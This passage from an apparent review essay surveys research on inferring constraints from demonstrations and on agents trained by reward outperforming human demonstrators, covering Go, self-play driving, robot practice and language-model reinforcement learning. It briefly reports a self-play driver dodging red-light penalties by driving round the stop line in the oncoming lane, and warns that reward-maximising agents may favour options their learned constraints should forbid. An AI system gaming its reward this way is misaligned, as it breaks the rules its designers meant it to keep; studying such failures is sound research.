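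Liu and colleagues describe a common assumption that avoids this problem, which is that demonstrators take every permitted action with some probability above zero, even if it isn't the best one. Enough recordings would then show every permitted action. The assumption fails for an option nobody has thought of, because its probability is zero even though no rule forbids it.

If the street has a 0.18 probability of being forbidden, taking it is worthwhile on average only if breaking a rule does less than 4.5 times as much harm as the shortcut does good. If the constraint is supposed to hold however much reward the agent loses, a cautious agent will avoid the street even though it is probably permitted.

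### A norm, an interface limit or an oversight

The instructor might avoid the street for any of these reasons:

| Reason | Example | What would make him take the street? | What should the learner do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A norm | Residents have asked drivers to keep out | Nothing, while the norm applies | Keep out |
| An interface limit | The training car is too wide | A narrower car | Use the street if its own car fits |
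| An option he has not considered | He has never noticed the street | Someone pointing it out | Find out whether it is permitted |

A learner that mistakes an interface limit or an oversight for a norm misses the improvement it was supposed to find, and one that mistakes a norm for an interface limit breaks the rule. In the case of the robot arm that outpaced its joystick demonstrations, the designers avoided the question by assuming that every restriction came from the joystick.

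The mathematics of constraint inference doesn't distinguish these reasons either. Scobee and Sastry represent a ban by removing runs from the list that the demonstrator chooses from. But runs that include an action the demonstrator can't perform, or hasn't thought of, are missing from that list too. Their algorithm therefore infers which runs are missing, and the designer then interprets them as forbidden.

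Liu and colleagues describe a method by Peng and Billard that less readily treats unfamiliar behaviour as forbidden. It first looks for cases that are reliably forbidden, then trains a classifier on those cases and the demonstrations. This should wrongly forbid fewer actions, but the method still needs a sound way to decide which cases are reliably forbidden.

### Wrong guesses about what people considered

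*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines what happens when a robot is wrong about the choice set, the list of options a person chose from. In its opening example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed a cheaper pack that contains more. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

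Their model of choice has the same form as Scobee and Sastry's, but here the robot infers the reward from the choice. If the robot has the wrong choice set, it compares the chosen option with the wrong alternatives.

The group tested this in four small grid worlds where a simulated person walked towards a goal and tried to avoid lava. They measured regret, the true reward the robot loses by using the wrong list instead of the right one. Each row of the table averages 24 random cases.

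| The robot's list of options | Did the person have the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too long | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some options missing, others wrongly added | Yes | 0.00 |
| Too long | No | 0.23 |
| Some options missing, others wrongly added | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, so a wrong list often made no difference to what the robot did. A few cases with very high regret account for the high average in the last row, where the largest regret was 24.7.

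In one example, the person has only two routes, both long and full of lava, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list leaves out the rejected route but includes several shorter routes with less lava. The person's choice is the worst on that list, so the robot infers that the person wants lava and long walks, when the person actually wants to avoid both.

If the robot knows every route the instructor considered but wrongly adds the unnoticed side street, the fourth row applies, and the mean regret is 0.23. The group also tested a more realistic oversight, in which a simulated person took the word "goal" to mean the end of the journey and never considered a route that stopped elsewhere. The best route avoided the lava but didn't end at the goal, so the person took a long one through lava. The robot assumed the person had considered the better route and rejected it, and the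 regret was 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should assume the person considered many options, because the worst errors happen when the robot leaves out options that the person did consider. This advice may suit reward inference better than constraint inference. If the designer includes an option that the demonstrator never considered, the demonstrator appears to have refused it, and a method that looks for constraints may treat it as forbidden. The experiments covered only rewards, and most of them used random sets of options rather than sets based on how people overlook things.

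### Treating every improvement as a violation

Recent work on constraint inference relies even more heavily on skilled demonstrators. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents CF-KKT, a method designed to infer constraints without recordings of unsafe behaviour. It uses two kinds of evidence.

One comes from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the best permitted point of a smooth problem under standard technical assumptions. Suppose an action is permitted when $c \le 0$. For a single choice, leaving out how actions affect later states, the conditions are

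$$\nabla r = \lambda \nabla c, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda c = 0.$$

If the demonstrator could still gain reward by moving further in some direction, then $\nabla r$ is not zero. Then $\lambda$ must be positive and $c$ must be zero, so the demonstrator is exactly at the limit. The instructor drives at 60 km/h although going faster would save time, so the equations imply a speed limit of 60, and they would imply the same limit if he were just driving more slowly than he needed to.

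The other kind of evidence comes from invented variations on the demonstrations. The method first learns from the recordings how actions change the state. It then takes a 24-step stretch, randomly changes the demonstrator's actions, and predicts where each variation would lead. It keeps the variations that would earn more reward than the original, including an estimate of the reward still to come, and trains a neural network to treat them as violations.

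Zhang and colleagues justify this with a short proof, which assumes that the demonstrator's run was the best permitted one. Suppose a variation earns more than the demonstrator did and breaks no constraint. Following it with the best permitted continuation would give a permitted run that beats the demonstrator's, which contradicts the assumption. So a variation that earns more must have broken a constraint.

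The proof therefore assumes the opposite of the creativity claim. If the instructor could save eight minutes without breaking any rule, the method would treat small changes in that direction as violations. An agent trained with the resulting constraint would avoid some of the improvements it was supposed to discover.

CF-KKT works well when demonstrators are skilled. In four simulated mazes, each method was scored on how closely its inferred forbidden region matched the true one, measured as the area the two regions shared divided by the total area they covered. CF-KKT averaged 0.707, and ICSDICE, the main earlier method, averaged 0.425. On five simulated robot tasks, CF-KKT committed 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than ICSDICE. It inferred constraints from safe demonstrations alone, whereas ICSDICE used additional recordings that could include violations.

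The group also checked the invented variations against the true constraints. On every robot task, at least 92% of the variations the method selected violated a constraint. But the demonstrators in these experiments were good at their tasks. In the mazes, they followed routes from a planning algorithm that searches for the shortest permitted path, so they were unlikely to overlook a shortcut. The group did not test demonstrators who miss good options.

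Even with skilled demonstrators, the method forbade too many steps. The group applied the learned constraints to recordings of mixed quality, in which the true constraint permitted between 26% and 77% of steps, depending on the task. A network trained only on the invented variations rejected every step. The full method accepted between 20% and 68%, fewer than the true constraint permitted on all five tasks.

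### Twenty people who each know one shortcut

A learner can allow for oversights if it knows how large they might be. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* gives the learner this information as a declared limit on each demonstrator's shortfall. If a demonstrator ignores an option, the learner can then conclude only that ignoring it caused a shortfall no larger than the limit, not that the option is bad.

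The main experiment used a grid with 20 hidden portals that could shorten a journey. Each demonstrator knew about one portal and planned routes as if the others didn't exist. The error was how far the truly best policy appeared to fall short under the learned reward, so zero would be ideal. It fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. A standard method that fits one reward to all the recordings hardly improved, from 0.564 to 0.550. It treated the portals as unattractive because most demonstrators walked past any given one.

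The experiment dealt with rewards, but the same reasoning could apply to constraints. If the instructor is never more than six minutes slower than the best permitted drive, his not using a side street that would save five minutes is only weak evidence that it is forbidden, because he may have overlooked it. If the street would save ten minutes, it must be forbidden or impossible for him to use.

The learner still needs a source for the limits, and a limit that is too generous rules out very little. The paper suggests starting with generous limits when the true ones are unknown, then tightening them while checking how well the learner performs. That requires an independent measure of performance, which for a constraint would mean another way to tell whether the agent was breaking a rule.

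Together, the demonstrators also need to cover the good options. In the full experiment, every portal had at least one demonstrator who knew about it. If all the demonstrators miss a good blend, adding more helps only when one of the new ones finds it.

### Choosing how strict to be

Another remedy is to accept that the learner will be uncertain and let the user decide how cautious it should be. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method in which the user sets a confidence level, such as 90%. The method then looks for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability.

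For a lane change, the method estimates what share of people would judge the manoeuvre safe. A beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a proportion, describes how sure the learner is. At 90% confidence, the method uses the value that the true share has a 90% chance of exceeding, rather than the average estimate.

Suppose that, before seeing any evidence, the learner treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With no evidence about a manoeuvre, the cautious estimate at 90% confidence is 0.10. If the evidence amounts to nine safe examples and no unsafe ones, the estimate rises to $0.1^{1/10} \approx 0.79$. In the real method, a neural network supplies these counts by comparing the new manoeuvre with the demonstrations. An action unlike any demonstration tends to get a low estimate, and a higher confidence level lowers it further.

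Raising the confidence level from 30% to 90% on a simulated walking robot led to fewer violations and less reward. When the group kept the level at 80% and increased the number of demonstrations from 100 to 300, the learner earned more reward and still broke the constraint in fewer than 20% of runs. A designer can therefore use the method to judge whether to collect more demonstrations.

This guarantee limits the risk of missing a rule, but the learner may still forbid actions that are allowed. A constraint that forbids everything would meet the guarantee at any confidence level the user chose, because it is at least as strict as the true constraint. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues also acknowledge that their method assumes infallible demonstrators and a known reward. If every demonstrator overlooks the side street, a thousand more drives may make the learner less cautious about the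 roads they use but won't show that the side street is open.

### Asking

When recordings leave it unclear whether an action is forbidden, asking the instructor can settle it. Suppose the instructor has passed a side street twice without taking it, and the learner now puts the probability of a ban at 0.18. The learner asks whether he knew the street was there. If he says yes, the probability rises to 0.92. If he says no, his avoidance was not evidence of a ban, and the probability returns to 0.1. The learner could also ask whether the street is forbidden, which would settle the matter if the instructor knows.

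Freedman and colleagues similarly suggest that a robot could look for choices that make little sense given its assumed list of options, then check the list with the person, though they left this for future work. Liu and colleagues mention research on learning from human interventions, where a person steps in while the machine is acting. An intervention can provide information about something the person would never have thought to demonstrate.

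People teach by demonstration because they can't write down all their rules. A learner can still ask them about particular cases, since judging a case is often easier than stating a general rule. Deciding what to ask is harder, because an agent can invent far more options than anyone has time to review. It makes sense to ask first about options that would earn a lot of reward and whose status is most uncertain. Even then, people may claim to have noticed something they missed, or give a hasty answer about a case they have never considered.

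Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, discuss an agent that Abel, MacGlashan and Littman designed in 2016 for a deliberately absurd problem. The agent doesn't know whether the ethical act is to bake people a cake, which would earn 1 point, or to kill three people, which would earn 3. It can ask a companion first. If both cases are equally likely and the wrong act earns nothing, killing without asking earns 1.5 points on average, baking without asking 0.5, and asking first 2. The agent therefore asks, but it would stop if asking carried a penalty of more than half a point. Knoks and Slavkovik object that its moral behaviour is incidental, because it asks only to maximise expected reward.

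### Did the Pac-Man agent learn a norm?

Knoks and Slavkovik also criticise Noothigattu and colleagues' system. They argue that we can call an agent's behaviour moral only if some reward function represents morality separately from the agent's other goals. The constraint policy $\pi_C$ doesn't meet this condition because its learned reward mixes points for playing well with an intended moral penalty, so they see no principled basis for calling $\pi_C$, or the agent's behaviour under it, moral. Knoks and Slavkovik acknowledge that Noothigattu and colleagues never call $\pi_C$ a moral policy, but they think the 2019 paper implies that it is one.

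They prefer a design by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that gives each value its own reward function and satisfies the values in order of importance. They also criticise its fixed order, because a promise may matter more than someone's welfare in one situation and less in another.

Noothigattu and colleagues could reply that the penalty for eating ghosts has its own weight, −0.97059 before any rescaling. The game rewards players for eating ghosts, so the negative sign can't have come from the game's reward. A designer could keep this weight as the norm and discard the others. The blend also has a practical purpose, because $\pi_C$ has to play the game whenever the orchestrator selects it, and a policy trained on the ghost penalty alone would have no reason to eat dots. Knoks and Slavkovik themselves don't think their criterion should be decisive.

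However, even the ghost weight combines the game's 200 points for eating a ghost with the demonstrator's penalty of 1000, because inverse reinforcement learning can infer only their total effect. To recover the penalty, a designer would have to convert the learned weights to the game's scale and then subtract the 200 points. Setting the scale by the weight for dots gives a penalty of about 3600 points, while setting it by the weight for losing gives about 2300. Both estimates correctly show that eating ghosts is penalized, but neither recovers the size of the penalty.

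A learned penalty doesn't prove there is a norm either. The agent that couldn't tell scared ghosts from dangerous ones also ate almost none, without any rule against it. If the group had applied their method to that agent's games, they would probably have found a penalty for eating ghosts too, even though the agent had only failed to recognise an opportunity.

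## What happened when games, cars, robots and language models went beyond demonstrations?

Most of the experiments described so far used small grids, old video games or simple simulated robots. Developers of much larger systems have also moved from copying people to learning from reward, and several compared the two methods directly.

### Go: better at the game, worse at predicting people

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, learned first from human games and then from games against itself. In 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) described its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and learned only by playing itself. Its reward was +1 for winning a game and −1 for losing.

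AlphaGo Zero uses one neural network, which looks at a position $s$ and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate $v$ of who will win. Before each move, the program also runs 1600 simulated continuations. At each point in a continuation, it tries the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)},$$

where $Q$ is the average result of that move so far, $P$ is the probability the network gave it, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ sets how much the search explores. The second term favours moves that the network likes but the search has rarely tried.

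The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so training adjusts the network to match the search's moves and to predict the winner. The improved network then makes the next search stronger.

The program also tries moves that it doesn't yet rate highly, which imitation has no equivalent way of doing. At the start of each search, random noise makes up a quarter of the move probabilities, so the program may try even a move that the network rates near zero.

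For comparison, the group trained a network of the same design on human games. They tested both networks on games between professionals:

| Test on professional games | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The self-trained network was worse at predicting professionals' moves, but the player that used it beat the human-trained player within the first 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network was also better at predicting winners, but the errors in their table show the reverse. The table fits the other results more easily, since a network can predict winners from knowledge of Go without knowing how professionals choose their moves.

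The comparison involves more than imitation and reward. The human games came from amateurs on an internet server, so the human-trained network learned from weaker players than the professionals it was tested on. AlphaGo Zero could also produce as many new games as it needed, and played 4.9 million in three days.

AlphaGo Master used the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and used some hand-made features. It beat top professionals 60–0, so starting from human games had not limited it to human level. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, later beat it 89 games to 11. The hand-made features may have contributed to that result, so the match doesn't show how much starting from human games mattered.

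AlphaGo Zero also provides the clearest evidence that skilled people can miss good options. People have studied Go for thousands of years and have developed standard sequences for the corners of the board, called joseki. The program rediscovered five common joseki but eventually favored variations that nobody had known.

However, Go provides little evidence about restraint. The program received a list of legal moves at every turn, so it could not break the rules, and nobody required it to respect any limit that would make winning harder.

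### Adding a reward to human driving

Traffic rules often make a journey slower, so driving is a better test of whether an agent can combine restraint with success. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a group from Waymo, Google and Berkeley trained a driving policy on human recordings and a reward together. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) maximised

$$J_r(\pi) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right],$$

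where $\mathcal D$ is the set of recordings. The second term is behavioural cloning, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The reward only penalises the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or of the road's edge. Everything else about good driving, including the traffic rules, has to come from the recordings.

The recordings covered more than 100,000 miles in San Francisco. The group tested the policies in ten-second scenes where other road users repeated their recorded movements. A classifier ranked the scenes by the risk of a collision or near miss. A scene counted as a failure if the car hit something or left the road.

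The table shows results for policies trained on the riskiest tenth of scenes. MGAIL, which is related to Ho and Ermon's frequency-matching method, trains in the simulator but without a reward from the designer.

| Method | Failures in the riskiest 1% of scenes | Failures in all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
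| Reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Reward and cloning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the riskiest scenes, the combination failed 38% less often than MGAIL. The group expected a reward to help most in these scenes because dangerous situations are rare in the recordings. But over all scenes MGAIL did slightly better, though the margin was about as large as the variation between training runs. MGAIL also covered more distance, so some of the combination's safety may have come from driving less far. In a separate test, a small reward for progress increased the distance without making the car much less safe.

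Reward alone did worst over all scenes. That policy swerved and changed speed abruptly, since nothing in its reward discouraged either.

The group also sorted 40 sampled failures from each of the two best methods by cause. The combination had fewer side-on scrapes than MGAIL (8 against 16) and left the road less often (2 against 8). But seven of its failures came from moving into the wrong lane or merging badly, against none for MGAIL. Lu and colleagues note that their policy gets no reward for following traffic rules and attribute a few failures to this. The sample is too small to measure how often the policy broke rules, and it includes cases of running a red light or taking the wrong lane only if a collision followed.

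### A driver that never saw a person drive

Apple's researchers used no human recordings. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) built a simulator called Gigaflow, in which one neural network controls up to 150 road users on a shared map. In a full training run, which took less than ten days, the road users drove 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9500 years of experience.

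The agents earn reward for reaching their goals and keeping to their lanes, and lose it for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, and running red lights or stop signs. Each agent gets its own random weights for most of these terms and observes only its own. The network therefore learns many styles of driving and has to handle reckless drivers nearby.

The group tested the network on 44,097 recorded scenes from Waymo, with a simple program controlling the other cars. The figures for behavioural cloning come from an earlier study by other researchers.

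| Driver | Collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded humans | 0.61% | 0.32% |
| Behavioural cloning | 4.59% | 1.11% |
| Gigaflow | 0.43% | 0.43% |

Gigaflow had less than a tenth as many collisions as the cloned driver. It didn't achieve this by driving slowly, since it drove 7% further in total than the human drivers did.

The comparison with people is less informative. The group examined Gigaflow's 187 collisions and judged that only five were both avoidable and Gigaflow's fault. In nearly all the others, the test program had steered another car into Gigaflow's, or the scene had begun with two road users overlapping. Many of the collisions attributed to the recorded humans probably have similar causes.

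The group measured rule-breaking in CARLA, a driving simulator with longer routes. On three sets of routes, Gigaflow's violation rates on the simulator's scale were 0 to 0.04 for red lights and 0 to 0.03 for stop signs. It was about as law-abiding as a hand-written expert program with access to exact information about traffic, which had rates of 0.02 to 0.06 for red lights and 0 to 0.02 for stop signs. The group reported no rule-breaking rates for a driver trained by imitation, so these tests can't show whether learning from reward makes a driver more or less law-abiding than copying people.

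Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also used the nuPlan benchmark, which rewards progress but does not count red-light violations in its score. They point out that running a red light can raise the score. A high score is therefore not evidence that a driver obeys red lights.

Apple's researchers wrote Gigaflow's rules into the reward as penalties, whereas the Pac-Man agent learned its constraint from demonstrations. Lowering the penalty for red lights makes the driver more willing to run them to reach its other goals, just as lowering $\lambda$ made Pac-Man eat ghosts.

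### What happens to rules that nobody writes down

A group in Estonia tried to build a similar driver for the city of Tartu. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, report that it fell well short of Gigaflow. Their driver had about a tenth as many parameters, and the better of its two versions trained on 57 simulated years of driving, compared with 9500 for Gigaflow.

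On the same CARLA routes, that version's rate of red-light violations was between 2.2 and 3.7. After watching 110 of these violations, the group estimated that 84% occurred because the light changed after the car had crossed the line, which CARLA counts as an offence but their training did not. In the other 16%, the car avoided the penalty by going round the line in the oncoming lane. As far as the group knows, Gigaflow modelled lights and penalties in much the same way, so it is unclear why Gigaflow rarely had this problem.

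Their tests on the map of Tartu are more informative about constraints because they covered rules that were missing from the reward. The map didn't distinguish stop signs from the more common yield signs, so the group treated every stop or yield line as a place to give way and set no penalty for crossing it. They then arranged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car facing one of these lines on a side road.

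The cars had learned to avoid each other and never collided, but they had not learned who should go first. The car on the main road had priority, yet it gave way in 59% of the encounters. Hiding the line from the driver changed who gave way in only one encounter.

That can work when every car runs the same policy, since both drivers decide who goes first in the same way. It is dangerous among people, who expect a driver on the side road to wait.

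The driver also handled pedestrians inconsistently. It stopped for someone waiting at a crossing in 39% of 64 tests. When the person was already walking across, it let them go first 85% of the time, usually by passing behind them, and drove across in front of them the other 15%. By contrast, it moved into the correct lane before a turn in all but one of 128 tests.

The driver had therefore learned some rules that helped it reach its goals or avoid collisions, but it did not reliably follow rules that mainly protect other people's expectations. Demonstrations could supply those rules. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to define in a reward whether a car has given way, so they suggest combining self-play with human recordings.

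### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested that combination in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. Their system is the closest in this section to the 2018 idea. The agent learns its task from reward and human-like behavior from a small number of demonstrations, although it learns a single policy instead of switching between two.

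The reward is +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The group first trained a policy $\tau$, called the anchor, by behavioural cloning on a small sample of human driving. They then trained the driver $\pi$ by self-play, with an added penalty for departing from the anchor:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\sum_a \tau(a \mid o)\,\log\frac{\tau(a \mid o)}{\pi(a \mid o)}\right].$$

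Here $o$ is what the driver observes. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Scobee and Sastry used to decide when to stop adding constraints. It is zero when the two policies agree and large when the driver almost never does something that the anchor often does.

Suppose the anchor slows down at a junction 80% of the time and keeps its speed the other 20%. A driver that reverses those proportions has a divergence of 0.83 from the anchor. A driver that slows down 1% of the time has a divergence of 3.19. The penalty is finite in both cases, so a large enough reward can outweigh it, as in the Pac-Man system.

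The group tested the drivers on 10,000 Waymo scenes not used to train them, with the other road users repeating their recorded movements. The group compared the drivers with SMART, an imitation method that it also fine-tuned in simulation.

| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Route completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% | 76.9% |
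| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 88.5% |
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 100.0% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 99.8% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 100.0% |

Adding half an hour of human driving demonstrations to self-play cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. The resulting driver had fewer than half as many of these collisions as SMART, which used about 2500 times as much data. It also far outperformed its own anchor, so it had not merely copied the demonstrations. But it left the road more often than a driver trained by self-play alone.

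Drivers trained with an anchor also had less severe collisions. Among drivers trained by self-play alone, 23.3% of at-fault collisions involved a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, above which the risk of serious injury rises sharply, compared with 2.0% among those trained with an anchor.

Both kinds of self-play driver nearly always reached their destinations, but the one trained without human data took 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for the one anchored to human data. Discounting encourages this speed because it makes a later arrival worth less. Videos of the tests suggest that the anchored driver took longer because it kept larger gaps, avoided cutting in and gave way at junctions, while the other drove very fast and swerved around traffic. Judged only by arrival time, self-play alone produces the better driver, and a person who takes longer looks like a poor demonstrator.

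Cornelisse and colleagues connect this with satisficing, the idea of "good enough" that Shah and colleagues also used. A driver who wants to arrive on time isn't trying to arrive as early as possible. Human drivers therefore give up some reward by behaving in ways that other people rely on, and a learner that collected that reward would be a worse driver.

*SPACeR* (2025), an earlier project, used the same approach with a much larger imitation model as its anchor. It gives a similar reason, that drivers trained only to maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people.

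These results are promising for the 2018 design, but they don't show that the driver kept the demonstrated rules. Cornelisse and colleagues counted collisions and departures from the road, and judged gaps and giving way mostly from videos. They didn't count red-light or stop-sign violations. The replayed road users couldn't react to the driver. On 200 especially difficult scenes, the driver's at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

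### Robots that practise after they are shown

People often have to steer a robot remotely to demonstrate a task, so their demonstrations can be slow for the same reason as the joystick recordings that Li and colleagues used. In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, a Physical Intelligence project, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) started with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and then let robots practise.

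The system is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. It learns from demonstrations, its own attempts, and corrections by a person who takes over when it goes wrong. After each attempt, a person records whether it succeeded. The robot loses one point per step and receives a large penalty if it fails, so the best policy succeeds quickly.

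A second network, $V$, predicts the total reward still to come. On a successful attempt, this is minus the number of steps remaining. The group uses it to judge each action by its advantage, which measures how much better things went than expected over the next $N$ steps:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t).$$

Suppose the network predicts that a robot will need 100 more steps, and ten steps later it predicts 80. The advantage is $-10 - 80 + 100 = 10$, so the robot made ten more steps of progress than predicted.

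Actions with an advantage above a threshold get the label "positive" and the rest get "negative". The robot then learns to imitate all of the recordings, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. During deployment, the group gives the robot the positive label to prompt the kind of action that turned out better than expected.

A small example shows how this improves on ordinary imitation. Suppose the recordings contain 80% slow grasps and 20% quick ones, and that 30% of slow grasps and 90% of quick ones earn the positive label. By Bayes' rule, the share of quick grasps among the positive actions is

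$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3} \approx 43\%.$$

A robot that imitated everything would grasp quickly 20% of the time. With the positive label, it does so 43% of the time.

Under the same formula, if quick grasps never appeared in the recordings, their share would stay at zero however well they worked. The robot can learn a new behaviour only if that behaviour appears in its own attempts, by accident or because the network generalises, or in a person's correction.

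Amin and colleagues tested the robots on folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making espresso with a commercial machine. On the two hardest tasks, espresso and mixed laundry, practice more than doubled successful attempts per hour and cut the failure rate by more than half. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. Both improvements are relative to versions of the system that had not practised the task, so they don't show how the robots compare with a person.

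The group treats every correction as a good action, but its remarks about corrections still support the reward claim. It says that even expert operators can't correct the robot with consistent quality or improve subtle things such as its overall speed. Stopping a robot from dropping a cup is easier than showing it the fastest way to fill one. This is a limit on what people can show through the equipment, not evidence that they lack ideas.

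The experiments didn't include a separate constraint. Spilling coffee or dropping part of the machine counted as failure, so the reward already covered those mistakes. One version of the laundry task counted a shirt as correctly folded only if its collar faced up, to test whether practice could remove a specific bad habit. This approach works only for faults someone has already identified.

### Does reinforcement learning teach language models anything new?

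Developers of language models met the same problem when they paid people to write example answers. Meta's 2023 paper "Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" notes that written examples limit a model to the skill of their writers, although people can recognise an answer better than one they could have written. This is a version of the reward claim, and the remedy is to learn from comparisons, as Brown and colleagues did for Atari games.

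A computer can often check answers in mathematics and programming without a person. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used such checks as rewards to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero to reason without showing it worked examples. It relied more on human data than AlphaGo Zero did, because it started from a base model, a network already trained to predict a vast amount of text.

That starting point led to a dispute about what the reward adds. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that the base model could already produce the lines of reasoning seen after reinforcement learning. On this view, training makes good answers more frequent but doesn't add new abilities. The range of problems a model can solve often shrinks as training goes on. Six popular training algorithms performed similarly, and all were far from making full use of what the base model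 could do.

To see how a model can improve and narrow at the same time, suppose it solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try. The chance that at least one of $k$ independent tries succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of tries and a harder one in 1%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of tries but never solves the second. With one try per problem, training raises the average success rate from 15.5% to 45%. But with 256 tries per problem, the base model is almost certain to solve the first and has a 92% chance of solving the second, while the trained model can solve only the first.

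This supports one part of the 2018 argument and undermines another. The base model often fails at tasks it is capable of, so imitation does miss some achievable reward, and reinforcement learning recovers some of it. But finding known solutions more reliably doesn't show that reinforcement learning can find solutions no demonstrator would have thought of.

The same study found that distillation, a form of imitation in which one model is trained on a stronger model's answers, can add new patterns of reasoning. So in this setting, imitating a stronger model extended what the model could do, while training for reward mostly made it more reliable.

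Whether training has made a model more reliable or given it a new ability depends partly on how many tries we allow. A language model gives nearly every sequence of words some tiny probability, so in principle it can already produce almost any solution. Suppose a proof needs 20 correct steps in a row and the base model gets each right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million tries. If training raises the chance at each step to 90%, the model succeeds in 12% of tries. The base model could already do each step, but the proof is new to anyone who can't run and check a million tries.

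Reinforcement learning has trouble getting started on a problem like this. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of success on each try, it will almost certainly get no reward in 64 tries and learn nothing. Giving it easier problems first might help, because it could become reliable at the individual steps before it had to combine them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) supports this side of the dispute, arguing that a curriculum, an ordered series of training problems, can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

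Language models have since proved mathematical results that no person had reached, so it is no longer plausible that human demonstrations limit what they can do. But we can't tell from a new proof whether reinforcement learning gave the model the ability or only made it reliable enough to use. To find out, researchers would have to give the base model the same problem, with the same number of tries and the same tools, and know in detail how the developers trained both models.

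None of this work addresses constraints. A program that checks only the final answer gives full reward for a correct one, even if the model violated a constraint while reaching it.

### Which parts of the argument do these cases support?

The original claim about reward concerned people who were trying to demonstrate a constraint. None of these projects recorded such people, so they can only test the broader idea that ordinary demonstrations earn less reward than is possible.

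| Case | Do demonstrations leave reward unclaimed? | Did the learner find something people had missed? | Which constraints did the researchers measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Yes | Yes, new corner sequences | None, because illegal moves were impossible |
| Waymo's combined driver | Yes, in risky scenes | Not shown | Rule-breaking only where it led to a collision |
| Gigaflow | Yes | Not shown | Red lights, stop signs and speed limits |
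| Tartu driver | No comparison with imitation | Not shown | Red lights, stop signs, giving way and crossings |
| Self-play with an anchor | Yes | Not shown | Collisions and leaving the road |
| $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ | Yes, mainly in speed and reliability | Not shown | None apart from the definition of success |
| Language models with checked answers | Yes | Disputed | None |

Evidence from several fields supports the reward claim, though for different reasons. Robot operators have awkward controls, recordings of drivers contain few emergencies, and a base model's solutions are unreliable. Better demonstrators would help with some of these problems, but even a skilled driver can't safely record hundreds of near misses.

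The creativity claim depends mostly on Go, where it concerns only how to win, not how to combine success with restraint. The driving system trained with self-play and half an hour of human data might have found a new way to combine them. It completed its routes with few collisions and drove more considerately than a system trained with self-play alone, but nobody checked whether it did anything a good human driver wouldn't.

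Only the driving studies measured limits separately from success at the task, and none made the comparison that the 2018 argument depends on. Apple's researchers and the Tartu group counted broken traffic rules but didn't give the same counts for a driver trained by imitation. Lu and colleagues and Cornelisse and colleagues compared their drivers with imitation, but mainly on collisions, road departures and progress. So it remains unknown whether a driver that outperforms its demonstrators breaks more of their rules than one that copies them.

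## Do the constraints hold once the agent optimises harder than people did?

An agent that outperforms its demonstrators reaches situations they never recorded, where it must infer what is permitted. Some of its inferences will be too lenient. Because the agent maximises reward, it may favour the very options that the learned constraint should have ruled out.

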